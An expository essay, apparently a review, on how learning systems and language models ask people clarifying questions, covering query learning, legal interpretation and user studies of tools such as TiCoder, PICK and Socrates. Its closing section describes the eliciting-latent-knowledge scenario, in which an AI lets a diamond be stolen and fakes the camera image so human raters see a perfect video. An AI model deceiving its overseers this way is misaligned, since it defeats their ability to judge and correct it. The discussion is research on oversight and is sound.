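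| hesitantly says "yes" | Weaker evidence, which needs checking | A choice between reasons on both sides | An answer still taking shape, which further questions may change |
| declines to answer | The answer exists, but the keeper can't find it | An accurate report | No answer yet, though asking again may produce one |

A person's confidence doesn't show whether they had a settled view. The casino customers may have been quite sure of both their choices and their prices. A learner can get some evidence by asking in two ways. For example, it could ask whether the ban covers scooters and, on another day, what fine a scooter rider should pay. A keeper who says "yes" and then sets the fine at zero probably had no settled view. Matching answers are some evidence of a settled view, but the keeper may have remembered the first answer and tried to be consistent.

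Different columns may be right about different cases. For example, the keeper may have had an answer about motorcycles, none about drones, and one about scooters that depends on the wording.

### When the label matters anyway

The idea behind Angluin and colleagues' nonstrictly correct rules is that any label will do if nothing settled the case. This is plausible for a blur that a learner has generated halfway between a 5 and a 7, because nobody wrote it or meant either digit by it, and no mail delivery depends on the label. An equally illegible digit on a real cheque is different, because the person who wrote it meant a particular digit and somebody will gain or lose money depending on how it is read.

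It is also implausible when an action depends on the verdict. Hart mentions a law against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines and a man who had taken an aeroplane. The court couldn't leave the plane unclassified, because it had to convict the man or let him go. Hart thought that a judge who ignored the consequences might as well toss a penny. A judge could instead reason that it is fairer to read a criminal law as an ordinary person would, even if that defeats other aims. That reason for a verdict doesn't depend on the legislators having thought about planes.

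A case can have better and worse verdicts even if there is no fact about what anyone meant, and the scooter is one such case. If the system only counts visitors by type, the keeper may not care how it classifies scooters. But if it locks the gates on scooters, somebody has to decide whether it should, and the answer shouldn't depend on which hypothesis the learner happens to have kept.

### Discovering an answer or making a law

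The keeper is the obvious person to decide. In Hart's account, someone who faces an unforeseen case can weigh the interests at stake and choose, which makes the original aim more definite. The learner then gets a usable label, but it reflects a rule the keeper has just made.

Fuller thought that this often misdescribes what happens. In an example he borrowed from Wittgenstein, someone says "Show the children a game", finds the children gambling with dice, and objects that this wasn't the sort of game they meant. That can be true even if the speaker had never thought of dice. Hart agreed that people sometimes recognise a new case as what they had meant all along, and that it would be misleading to call this a mere decision. But he thought it rare in law, where judges usually have to choose between several almost equally attractive options. He allowed that Fuller's account might better describe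 how people interpret their own intentions and wishes. If so, a learner that asks someone about their own instruction is more likely than a court to find an answer that was already there.

A feeling of recognition is weak evidence that there was a fact about what the person meant. Koriat and Sorka's students presumably felt they were reporting what they thought, even when a story had swayed their answers.

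The difference affects what the learner can infer. If the keeper had always meant to keep out anything faster than a pedestrian, a "yes" about scooters is also evidence about skateboards. If the keeper has just banned scooters because of a complaint that morning, the answer may not tell the learner anything about skateboards. The learner can ask the keeper to give a reason with the verdict and to say whether it is an old one.

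Even a careful keeper may make different rules depending on the order of the questions. Suppose the keeper scores things by how much they disturb people, from 0 for a pushchair (allowed) to 10 for a car (banned), and treats each new thing like the most similar one already decided. An electric scooter scores 4 and an electric moped 6. If the scooter comes up first, the keeper allows it because it is closer to the pushchair than to the car, and then allows the moped because it is closest to the scooter. If the moped comes up first, the same method bans both.

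- If the learner asks about the moped first, the keeper bans it, because 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. The scooter is then closer to the banned moped than to the pushchair, so the keeper bans it too.
- If the learner asks about the scooter first, the keeper allows it, because 4 is closer to 0. The moped is then closer to the permitted scooter than to the car, so the keeper allows it too.

These order effects differ from those in the trolley experiments, where the order seemed irrelevant to the question. Here the keeper is following precedent, which is normally a sensible way to apply a rule. But this means that a learner that chooses the order of its questions also determines what the rule becomes, even though no one intended it to.

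Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, discusses a story about an isolated tribe, adapted from the philosopher Mark Wilson. The tribe's members will call an aeroplane a bird if they first see one in the air, but not if they first find one lying in the jungle. Jackman asks whether later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. If it can, each version of the tribe could be right about what "bird" had meant all along. That would make a learner's influence hard to see, because whichever law its questions produced could count as what the keeper had meant.

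The learner can reduce its influence by showing the keeper the scooter and the moped together, before asking for a verdict on either. If the keeper compares each of them only with the pushchair and the car, the scooter is allowed and the moped is banned, which gives a third law. The keeper could then look at all three laws and pick one. This still depends on the learner thinking to include the moped.

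## Is a rule easier to judge than a case?

A keeper who picks one of three possible laws is judging whole rules instead of single cases. In the story of the tank photographs, one question of this kind ("Do you mean tanks or sunshine?") would have settled the matter without anyone having to judge a blurred image. But to pick a law sensibly, the keeper has to work out how each one would apply in the park, including to things that nobody has brought there yet.

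### Proposals and counterexamples

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the *equivalence query*, the question that requires the most from a person. The learner proposes a rule. If it agrees with the person's own rule on every possible input, the person says "yes" and the learner stops. Otherwise, the person gives a counterexample, which can be any input that the proposed rule gets wrong.

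Suppose the learner has narrowed the ban on vehicles down to three possible rules: it covers anything with a motor, anything with wheels, or anything that carries a person. The learner could propose these one at a time, but Angluin describes a faster method, which is to propose a rule that classifies each input as most of the remaining rules do. In this case, the proposed rule would ban anything with at least two of the three features.

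1. The learner proposes this ban. The keeper, who only wants to keep out motors, replies that it is wrong about bicycles.
2. The rules about wheels and about carrying a person would both ban bicycles, so the learner drops them.
3. Only the ban on motors is left, and the learner has its answer.

A drone would have worked as well as a counterexample, because the proposal allows drones and the keeper doesn't. Every counterexample to a majority proposal eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can find the right one of a thousand rules with at most nine proposals. Proposing the rules one by one can take 999. But a majority proposal may be a rule that nobody would think of. "At least two of these three features" is already a strange rule to show a park keeper, and a majority proposal based on a thousand rules could take pages to write down.

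Even with a simple proposal, the keeper has to read it correctly and then search for a case it gets wrong. With a membership query, the learner does the searching. If the keeper finds nothing, the proposal may be right, or the keeper may have missed a case. For example, a keeper might approve a ban on motors and only later remember the park's own lawnmower.

Some rules are easy to check. Angluin's example is a learner that has to find out which poker hands beat which. If it proposes that a hand wins when it contains two or three cards of the same value, any player can object that a pair of twos loses to a pair of jacks. But poker players know the rules by heart. In general, Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries even from an expert, and suggested testing each proposal on random labelled cases instead. The learner accepts its i-th proposal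 if it agrees with the labels of

(1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

cases. The chance that it ever accepts a rule with an error rate of ε or more is then at most δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, this takes 369 cases for the first proposal and 439 for the second. One question about a rule has turned into several hundred questions about cases, and a mistake that only shows up in rare cases can still get through.

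### Smaller questions about rules

Angluin also required the learner to cope with whatever counterexample it gets, which can make equivalence queries nearly useless. Suppose the keeper bans exactly one of 1,024 items. The learner proposes banning one item, and the keeper truthfully replies that this item is fine. If the keeper always answers this way, the learner may need 1,023 proposals. But each wrong proposal is wrong about two items, the one it bans and the one it should have banned. If the keeper names one of the two at random, half of the replies reveal the banned item, and the learner makes about two wrong proposals on average. Angluin and Dohrn later studied random counterexamples of this kind. Ordinary conversation is even more efficient, because someone who hears the wrong item will usually name the right one.

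A learner can also limit where the person has to look. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) describes a query that Balcan and Hanneke studied in 2012, in which the learner picks a set of examples from its data and asks for one with a particular label. For instance, it could show the army fifty photographs it has labelled as tanks and ask for one that isn't. To answer "there isn't one", people only have to check those fifty photographs. But the learner has to present every example it asks about, which Kontonis and colleagues consider impractical when this means a whole dataset.

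They propose *region queries* instead. The learner describes a region and asks whether everything in it has a certain label. Suppose there are a thousand points on a page and the rule is a straight cut with "yes" on one side. Two lines can always divide the points into four groups of about a quarter each. The cut can cross each of these lines only once, so it misses at least one of the four regions, and all the points in that region have the same label. The learner asks whether each region is all "yes" and whether it is all "no", so it needs at most eight questions to label about a quarter of the points. It then repeats the process on the rest. A thousand points take roughly 200 questions and a million take roughly 400. Wang and Dughmi's learner reduced the number of questions similarly, but it did so by asking about invented points, while this one asks only about real points.

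The regions can't always be so simple. Kontonis and colleagues proved that for some kinds of rule, a learner can make such savings only with regions about as complicated as the rules themselves. They measure complexity by *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A person who can't follow the rule will probably have trouble with the regions too.

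Describing a region could still help when the learner can't produce a usable case. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours. A system may struggle to generate an artificial X-ray with exactly the features it wants to ask about, so it may do better to describe them. For example, it could ask a radiologist whether every round shadow with a jagged edge is a tumour. The radiologist then doesn't have to interpret an illegible picture, but does have to search for an exception, because a single one makes the answer "no".

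### Saying "yes" too often

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check *formal specifications*, which are rules that state in logical notation what a robot must do and when. Researchers often claim that people can interpret these specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

The 62 participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game. If not, they also had to say whether it allowed blue to lose or was impossible to meet. On average, they got 45% of 30 questions right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have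 scored about 50%.

People answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Somebody checking a learner's proposal could easily do the same, by trying it on a few familiar cases and approving it when those come out right.

Participants saw some of the specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

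In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance through active learning, meaning the classroom method of learning by doing, not the machine-learning technique. Accuracy averaged 65% and didn't differ significantly between people given no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback, so the teaching can't explain why accuracy was higher than in 2023.

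Both experiments asked people to predict what a rule would lead to, which is harder than recognising a rule they already have in mind. But a keeper who wants quiet paths and safe toddlers has much the same task when a learning system proposes a rule, because the keeper must predict whether the rule would achieve those aims.

### Browsing programs or answering questions

Several direct comparisons of rules with cases come from research on computer programs. In *programming by example*, a user shows the computer a few examples of the output they want, and it writes a program to produce the rest. As many as 10³⁰ programs may fit the examples. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues mention a Microsoft product that began displaying its highest-ranked program after users complained that they couldn't see what it was doing. One expert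 user responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

Mayer and colleagues built a tool that let users resolve the ambiguity in two ways. Users could browse the programs, which the tool translated into English, and swap parts of them for alternatives. Or they could answer questions about places in their own file where the programs gave different results, such as whether to extract "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards" as an author's name.

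Twenty-nine people, nearly all with programming experience, extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. Each person had the questions for one file, the browser for another, and neither for the third. The researchers counted errors at 31 places they had selected in advance. The questions reduced errors (p = 0.01). Browsing seems to have helped too, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06), and the two did not differ significantly. Neither significantly changed how long people took.

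People rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for browsing. Twenty-seven of the 29 used the questions when they had them, but only 13 used the program browser, and nine of those 13 didn't report trying any of the alternatives. So if browsing reduced errors, it probably wasn't because people picked better programs. The researchers suggest that having a program on the screen made people look at their results for longer, though the completion times don't clearly show this. More than 50 other people gave up before finishing, so the ratings come only from those patient enough to finish.

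Prasad, Austen and colleagues separated the two kinds of judgment more cleanly in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, works with *regular expressions*, which are formulas that define which strings of characters to accept. A language model generates several formulas, and PICK finds strings that some of them accept and others reject. The user accepts or rejects each string, and PICK discards a formula once two answers contradict it.

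In the experiment, participants read an English description and had to find the formula that matched it. One group of 50 chose one of four formulas or answered that none was right. Another group of 50 judged strings while seeing the formulas, and a third group of 50 judged strings without seeing them.

| The formula should accept... | Chose a formula | Judged strings, formulas visible | Judged strings, formulas hidden |
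|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's, with a b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Valid times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid calendar dates (none of the formulas was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names for variables in a program | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The first row shows how a case can reveal what people miss in a rule. Nineteen people chose a formula that accepts only words with an even number of letters. It wrongly rejects "aba", which anyone can see fits the description because its second letter is a b. Experience didn't prevent such mistakes. Of the 13 people who chose from the list and regularly used regular expressions, none got both this problem and the dates right.

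The result for dates probably makes PICK look better than it is. None of the four formulas on the list was right, so a participant who judged strings got the problem right by eliminating all four, which careless answers can also do. In pilot rounds, when a single contradiction eliminated a formula, many people eliminated every one. The result for words is better evidence, because there the right formula had to remain on the list.

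Seeing the formulas alongside the strings made no significant difference. People did worse on clock times with the formulas in view. This could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but some may have misread a formula and then judged the strings by their misreading. Prasad and colleagues also tried PICK on policies for who may access what, where it again improved accuracy. They tried it on temporal logic too, where novices who judged cases did as well as people with training.

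### Questions about behaviour

A question can cover a whole class of cases without stating a complete rule. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) built Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about what a program should do. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one for every original record? The answer applies to every table with repeated users.

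Socrates can also describe an imaginary case in words. Suppose Alice wants a program that blurs every face in her photographs except her own, and four programs fit the example she has given. Socrates asks her to imagine a photograph of three people: Alice, who is blonde and smiling; X, who is smiling but not blonde and stands furthest to the left; and Y, who is blonde but not smiling. It then asks who should stay unblurred.

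| The program blurs... | Who stays unblurred |
|---|---|
| everyone except Alice | Alice |
| everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X |
| everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y |
| everyone who isn't furthest to the left | X |

Each program gives a different answer, so any reply leaves only one. A real photograph that separated the programs might show a crowd, and Alice would have to go through it face by face. In principle, Socrates looks for the question with the highest value of

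(1 − largest share of programs with the same answer) − λ × complexity

where complexity reflects the number of conditions in the question. In the example, the part in brackets is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Unlike in the earlier score for realistic queries, λ here penalises questions for being hard to read, not for being unusual.

Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, but gave the right output for a concrete input only 64.1% of the time. The gap was small for tables (94% against 87%) and large for photographs, where students misidentified or overlooked things. But picking one of a few answers is easier than typing out a table or marking every object in a picture, and students could sometimes guess right. The comparison would have been fairer if they had also been given a choice of outputs for the concrete inputs.

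Barnaby and colleagues also ran 157 tasks in which a program answered every question correctly. Socrates found the intended program every time. Rival methods, which could ask only about a fixed collection of inputs, chose a wrong program in about 15% to 24% of tasks, mostly because the remaining candidates gave the same output for every input in the collection.

People can also volunteer part of a rule. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, dropped equivalence queries because they doubted that non-experts could answer them. Their learner asks for verdicts on single sequences of events and, if the user can give one, a hint about what matters. In their example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another, but hints only that a delivery should follow a pickup. The learner first searches the rules that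 fit this hint, and later asks about a robot that picks up twice and then delivers once. The user rejects this sequence, which reveals the part of the rule that the hint left out. The learner needed 16 verdicts with the hint and 20 without.

Across 36 target rules, correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. When the learner used hints only to decide which rules to compare first, wrong hints never kept it from finding the right rule. Limiting the role of people's statements about rules in this way seems sensible, given how often people approved bad specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment. But a program played the user, so the results don't show how often people's hints would be correct.

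### Showing a rule with the cases in dispute

A rule shows the learner which other cases a verdict covers. If the keeper says that the ban covers everything with a motor, the learner also knows that it covers mopeds, drones and motorized devices that don't exist yet. If the keeper only says "no" to the scooter, the learner doesn't know whether any of these are banned. But because the rule "no motors" doesn't mention wheelchairs, a keeper can approve it without noticing that it bans electric ones.

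The consequences of a formula can be even harder to see. In 2018, Mindermann and colleagues proposed *active inverse reward design*, in which the user picks among candidate reward functions, the formulas a robot uses to score outcomes. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for delivering coffee and loses 1 point for every metre of carpet it crosses. If there are 10.5 metres of carpet in the way, a delivery scores −0.5, so the robot stays where it is. Reducing the penalty slightly, to 0.9, raises the score to 0.55, and the robot brings the coffee. Yet doubling both the original reward and penalty wouldn't change what the robot does. Someone choosing between such formulas needs to see what the robot would do under each.

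One compromise is to show each rule together with the cases on which it differs from its rivals. Siu and colleagues suggest moving in this direction by asking people which of several specifications is valid, to get around the bias towards "yes", and by showing examples of the plans that each one allows. The PICK experiment comes close to testing the compromise. Adding strings to the list of formulas helped a lot on two of the four problems, but adding the formulas to the strings didn't help. When people can barely read a rule, they seem to rely entirely on the cases. A rule as plain as "no motors" might help more, but none of these experiments used rules like that.

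Plain wording is also risky if it doesn't match what the system has learned. A trained network doesn't contain the sentence "there is a tank in the picture", so a person or another program has to describe its rule in words. If the network has really learned to spot anything that looks like a tank from the front, the army will approve the description "tank" without learning that the network also accepts the plywood cut-outs. Socrates has a similar but smaller risk, because a language model translates its questions from logic into English without a formal check, though Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible for such simple statements. Cases guard against this mismatch as long as the learner runs the actual network on them and doesn't rely on the description.

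A display of disputed cases can also miss mistakes, because it leaves out everything the candidates agree on. If every candidate law bans electric wheelchairs, no wheelchair will appear on the screen, and the keeper will pick a law with that mistake. An equivalence query lets the keeper bring up a case the learner left out. A learner that displays disputed cases can allow this too by inviting people to add their own, as PICK does with strings. The keeper can then add the wheelchair or the lawnmower without having to certify that the law contains no other mistakes.

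## Do language models ask questions that people can answer?

A language model could help the park keeper find the missing cases by listing the things people bring into parks, probably including electric wheelchairs. It can describe each one in plain English, so the keeper never has to interpret a blur. But the keeper may still have no settled view about scooters, misread the question, or answer differently next week.

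### From a vague request to a question

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a program that finds "the shared elements from two lists". *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses this request to illustrate TiCoder, a system that finds out what programmers want by asking them about tests. If both lists contain the number 3 twice, the request doesn't settle whether the result should contain it once or twice. TiCoder works as follows:

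1. It has a language model write many programs that could fit the request. Each program is one interpretation.
2. It has the model write tests too. For example, a test might state that the lists 3, 3, 5 and 3, 3, 8 should give 3, 3.
3. It runs every program on every test and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. It asks the programmer whether the test is right. If the programmer says "no" to the example above, the result should contain each number only once.
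5. It discards the programs that contradict the answer, then asks about another test or stops.

TiCoder finds the most even split by dividing the size of the smaller group of programs by the size of the larger. A 50–50 split scores 1, a 60–40 split scores 0.67, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. This is Dasgupta's rule applied to a sample of hypotheses. The programmer can also answer "undefined" if the program was never supposed to handle the input (the square root of −4, for instance), in which case TiCoder discards nothing.

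In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to ambiguous requests in general. The model reasons about possible solutions, then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. This method resolved ambiguity better than having the model reason only about which question to ask.

The weak point is the sample, because no answer can select the interpretation a person has in mind if the model never generated it. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder on a standard set of Python problems, taking the answers to its questions from the known solutions. One version of GPT-4 wrote a correct program 67% of the time without any questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. But for 13% of the problems, none of the 100 programs it had written was correct,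 so more questions could not have raised the figure above 87%.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, left the choice of question entirely to the model. They told GPT-4 what it was supposed to find out, showed it the conversation so far, and told it to write the most informative question it could. They tried three forms of question:

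- An edge case, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss.
- A yes-or-no question, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- An open question, such as what hobbies the person has and why they enjoy them.

The topics were which online articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each of the 388 participants used one method on one topic for up to five minutes. For comparison, some wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and others labelled real articles.

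Everyone then judged a set of test cases. The final version of the paper, published under the same title (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), lists 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread and 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated how likely they were to say "yes" to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it put "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said "yes" and 0.2 when they said "no". The main measure was how much this score improved on GPT-4's score before any conversation, with extra credit for improving quickly.

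Open questions worked best for articles, where they significantly beat both the written paragraphs and the labels on real examples. On email addresses, only the edge cases significantly beat asking nothing, and the written paragraphs did slightly worse than asking nothing. On stealing bread, all three forms beat asking nothing, but none was clearly better than a paragraph. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic, though on bread the difference could have been due to chance. The questions mostly saved time, since many of the differences between methods were no longer significant by the end of the five minutes.

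People generally found answering the questions, especially edge cases and yes-or-no questions, less demanding than writing a paragraph. The people who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. On articles, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted "user@domain.edu".

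So people could answer most of these questions well enough for a model to predict what they would say a few minutes later. But they could look back at the conversation while judging the test cases, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have said the same a month later.

Letting people answer in their own words probably helped. When asked about stealing from the corporation, one participant replied that stealing would be fine to feed a family but not to get back at the company, a distinction that a "yes" or "no" would have lost.

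Some questions were still easy to answer but hardly worth asking, like the ones about wind and elevation that Soares imagined. After one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral, a smaller model, kept asking about it for more than ten turns, including whether such stories might affect the design of emergency shelters, until the participant asked to talk about something else.

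In another conversation, GPT-4 asked, "Should an email address contain at least one period (.) after the @ symbol?" The participant said "no" but later accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise, and it led a newer model, GPT-4o, to predict wrongly that the person would reject the address. But "no" could mean either that an address doesn't need a period there or that it mustn't have one, and the first meaning is compatible with accepting "user@domain.edu".

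### Programmers judging tests

Fakhoury and colleagues also tried TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks, picking the correct program from five suggestions or reporting that none was correct. They got no help on one task. On another, they first approved or rejected two tests, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers. On the third, they saw only the tests' inputs and had to supply the outputs themselves.

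| | No tests | Approving or rejecting tests | Supplying the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement from supplying outputs could have been due to chance. Both methods significantly reduced the workload. The differences in time weren't significant.

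The conditions were favourable. The researchers chose tests that would each remove one or two wrong programs, took the tasks from the same standard set of Python problems, and answered participants' questions about the instructions. The study therefore shows that programmers can check a test against somebody else's stated intention, but not how well they would do if they had to work out their own.

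Fakhoury and colleagues think people need to be able to skip a test, because a mistaken answer permanently removes the correct program. Answering "undefined" isn't the same as skipping, because it means the input falls outside the program's job, and someone who is unsure isn't claiming that.

### Knowing when to ask

The programmers' questions came from a system built to ask them. An ordinary assistant first has to notice that a request is ambiguous, and it may not find the same requests ambiguous as people do. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. Two labelled sentences weren't enough to show whether the label depended on the animal or the place. When the instructions named the right feature, people made no mistakes on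 five of the six tasks, and the best model came close. Without that information, both mostly had to guess.

The exception was a task in which the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. People, unlike the models, got every answer right without being told this. Someone who finds it obvious that negation matters may not think to mention it, so a model that doesn't share this assumption would have to ask. With up to 20 labelled examples, however, the best model did better than people, although both did worse than an ideal learner.

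Models often fail to ask at the right time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) puts this down partly to their training, which mainly teaches them to answer questions, not to decide when to ask one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that merely instructing models to clarify made them either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with a reward that compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

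gain = log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

"Can you tell me more?" will earn little if the reply is as vague as the question.

Training of this kind can greatly change how often a model asks questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of incomplete instructions, and its decisions about whether to ask were correct 84% of the time.

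Asking more isn't always better. *LHAW* (2026) examined the questions that agents asked during long tasks, using another model to classify the faults. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26% of runs, and in 48% of the runs in which the task failed. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

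Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, are unusual in treating answerability as a goal of its own. They removed details from software bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They also looked at which questions a user could be expected to answer. A user can answer "What URL appears in the error message?" because they have seen the message. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be more useful, but a typical user wouldn't know it. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the user no guidance.

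They trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. The agent fixed 36.8% of bugs with either the small model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. This suggests many of GPT-5's questions were unnecessary.

### When a model plays the user

GPT-5, given the complete bug report, answered those questions about bugs in place of a real user. Another copy of GPT-5 judged whether each question was answerable by checking whether the complete report contained the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that real users may know more or less than the report contains. Someone who wrote a vague report may have closed the error message without reading it.

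A simulation like this can show that a question is useful if someone answers it, but not that a person could answer it, because the designers have already supplied the answer or a rule for producing one. If they tell a model to play a park keeper who wants quiet paths and doesn't mind scooters, the model will promptly answer that scooters are fine. The real keeper may never have thought about scooters, and no instruction to the model can reveal what the keeper would say. The same problem affects the earlier experiments in which a classifier labelled every smear. It is harder to notice with a language model, because the replies are in ordinary sentences and can even imitate hesitation.

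TiCoder's simulated users could also answer questions that real people might not be able to, because their answers came from a known solution. Fakhoury and colleagues note that a program can instantly check a test about the 100th prime number, but a person probably can't. They therefore describe their results with simulated users as an upper bound on what real users would achieve.

Li and colleagues checked their simulated users against real ones. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer the questions as each of them. The methods that did well with simulated users generally also did well with real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for stealing bread. A typical description for that topic was "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics", which gives the simulated person a ready-made theory that few real participants would have had. The simulation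 may have failed here because, of the three topics, stealing bread is the one real people are least likely to have settled views on.

Larger comparisons have found similar problems in simulated customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users made the agents' work easier, which inflated their success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Neither study was about whether people can answer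 disambiguation queries, but both give good reason to test that with people rather than models.

### Questions that suggest their own answers

A well-written question can also make one answer seem right. The best evidence comes from a task in the TiCoder study, which was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every programmer approved this answer when the test showed it, but half of them wrote 3 when the test left the answer blank.

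Seeing the 0 may have reminded people that the count started there, in which case the question helped them. But some may have approved it because it looked plausible, and Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people wouldn't always have caught the mistake if the test had shown a 3. People didn't approve everything, because on another task everyone rejected both tests, which showed wrong outputs. Only a handful of people saw each version. A proper experiment would show some people the 0 and others the 3, and count how many approved each.

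The risk is greater when the suggested answer is usually right. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that, on benchmarks, the first test suggested by an early version of TiCoder matched the intended program for 61% of the problems in one set and 73% in another. Someone who approved every first test without reading it would therefore be right most of the time, but their approval would carry no information. A system could check for this by occasionally including a test that is plainly wrong.

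Leaving the answer blank avoids suggesting one, but accuracy in the user study was lower when the answer was blank (64% against 84%, a difference that could have been due to chance). A learner that can ask several people could instead show some of them one answer and the rest the opposite. If most people approve whichever answer they see, the learner has found out very little about what they want.

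Li and colleagues looked for signs that their chatbot had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had talked to the chatbot with the share among people who had only written a paragraph, and found no systematic difference. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only group averages, as in the experiments on wording and order, and the chatbot had no answer to promote.

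Clarifying questions can affect what people accept afterwards, too. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as buying earbuds or choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two possible answers. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% found answering them an effort. But they had to pick one of the two answers, so the study doesn't show how often they would have said "neither" or "I don't know".

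Two of every three recommendations the assistant then made broke one of the user's stated requirements. In one case, the user needed a smart lock within a week and had just told the assistant they would rather install it themselves. The assistant recommended a lock they could install themselves, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
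| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences, so the questions had partly worked. But these people overlooked or tolerated more mistakes, particularly on the subjects they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on one of those subjects and 43% of recommendations with a mistake elsewhere.

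Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions caused this or whether it came from recommendations that visibly reflected people's answers. People may reasonably have felt that the assistant had understood them, and about the installation it had. But this means that a person's approval of the final result is weaker evidence for a learner after a round of good questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should check most carefully the parts of its answer that it has already asked about, because the user is less likely to check them.

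## What if the outcome is beyond what people can understand?

When an assistant recommended a smart lock that would arrive too late, its users could have noticed the mistake by reading more carefully. Careful reading won't help if a system carries out a plan with thousands of steps that nobody can follow. People then have to judge the plan by its visible results, and the system can make those look good by deceiving whoever is watching.

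### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs a vault with a diamond in it. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a false picture in front of the camera, so that the video would still look perfect.

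To predict that video, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the picture will be false. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the AI's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Getting the reporter to answer honestly is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious way to train the reporter, on videos that people have labelled, could produce either of two very different reporters, because both would fit the labels. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

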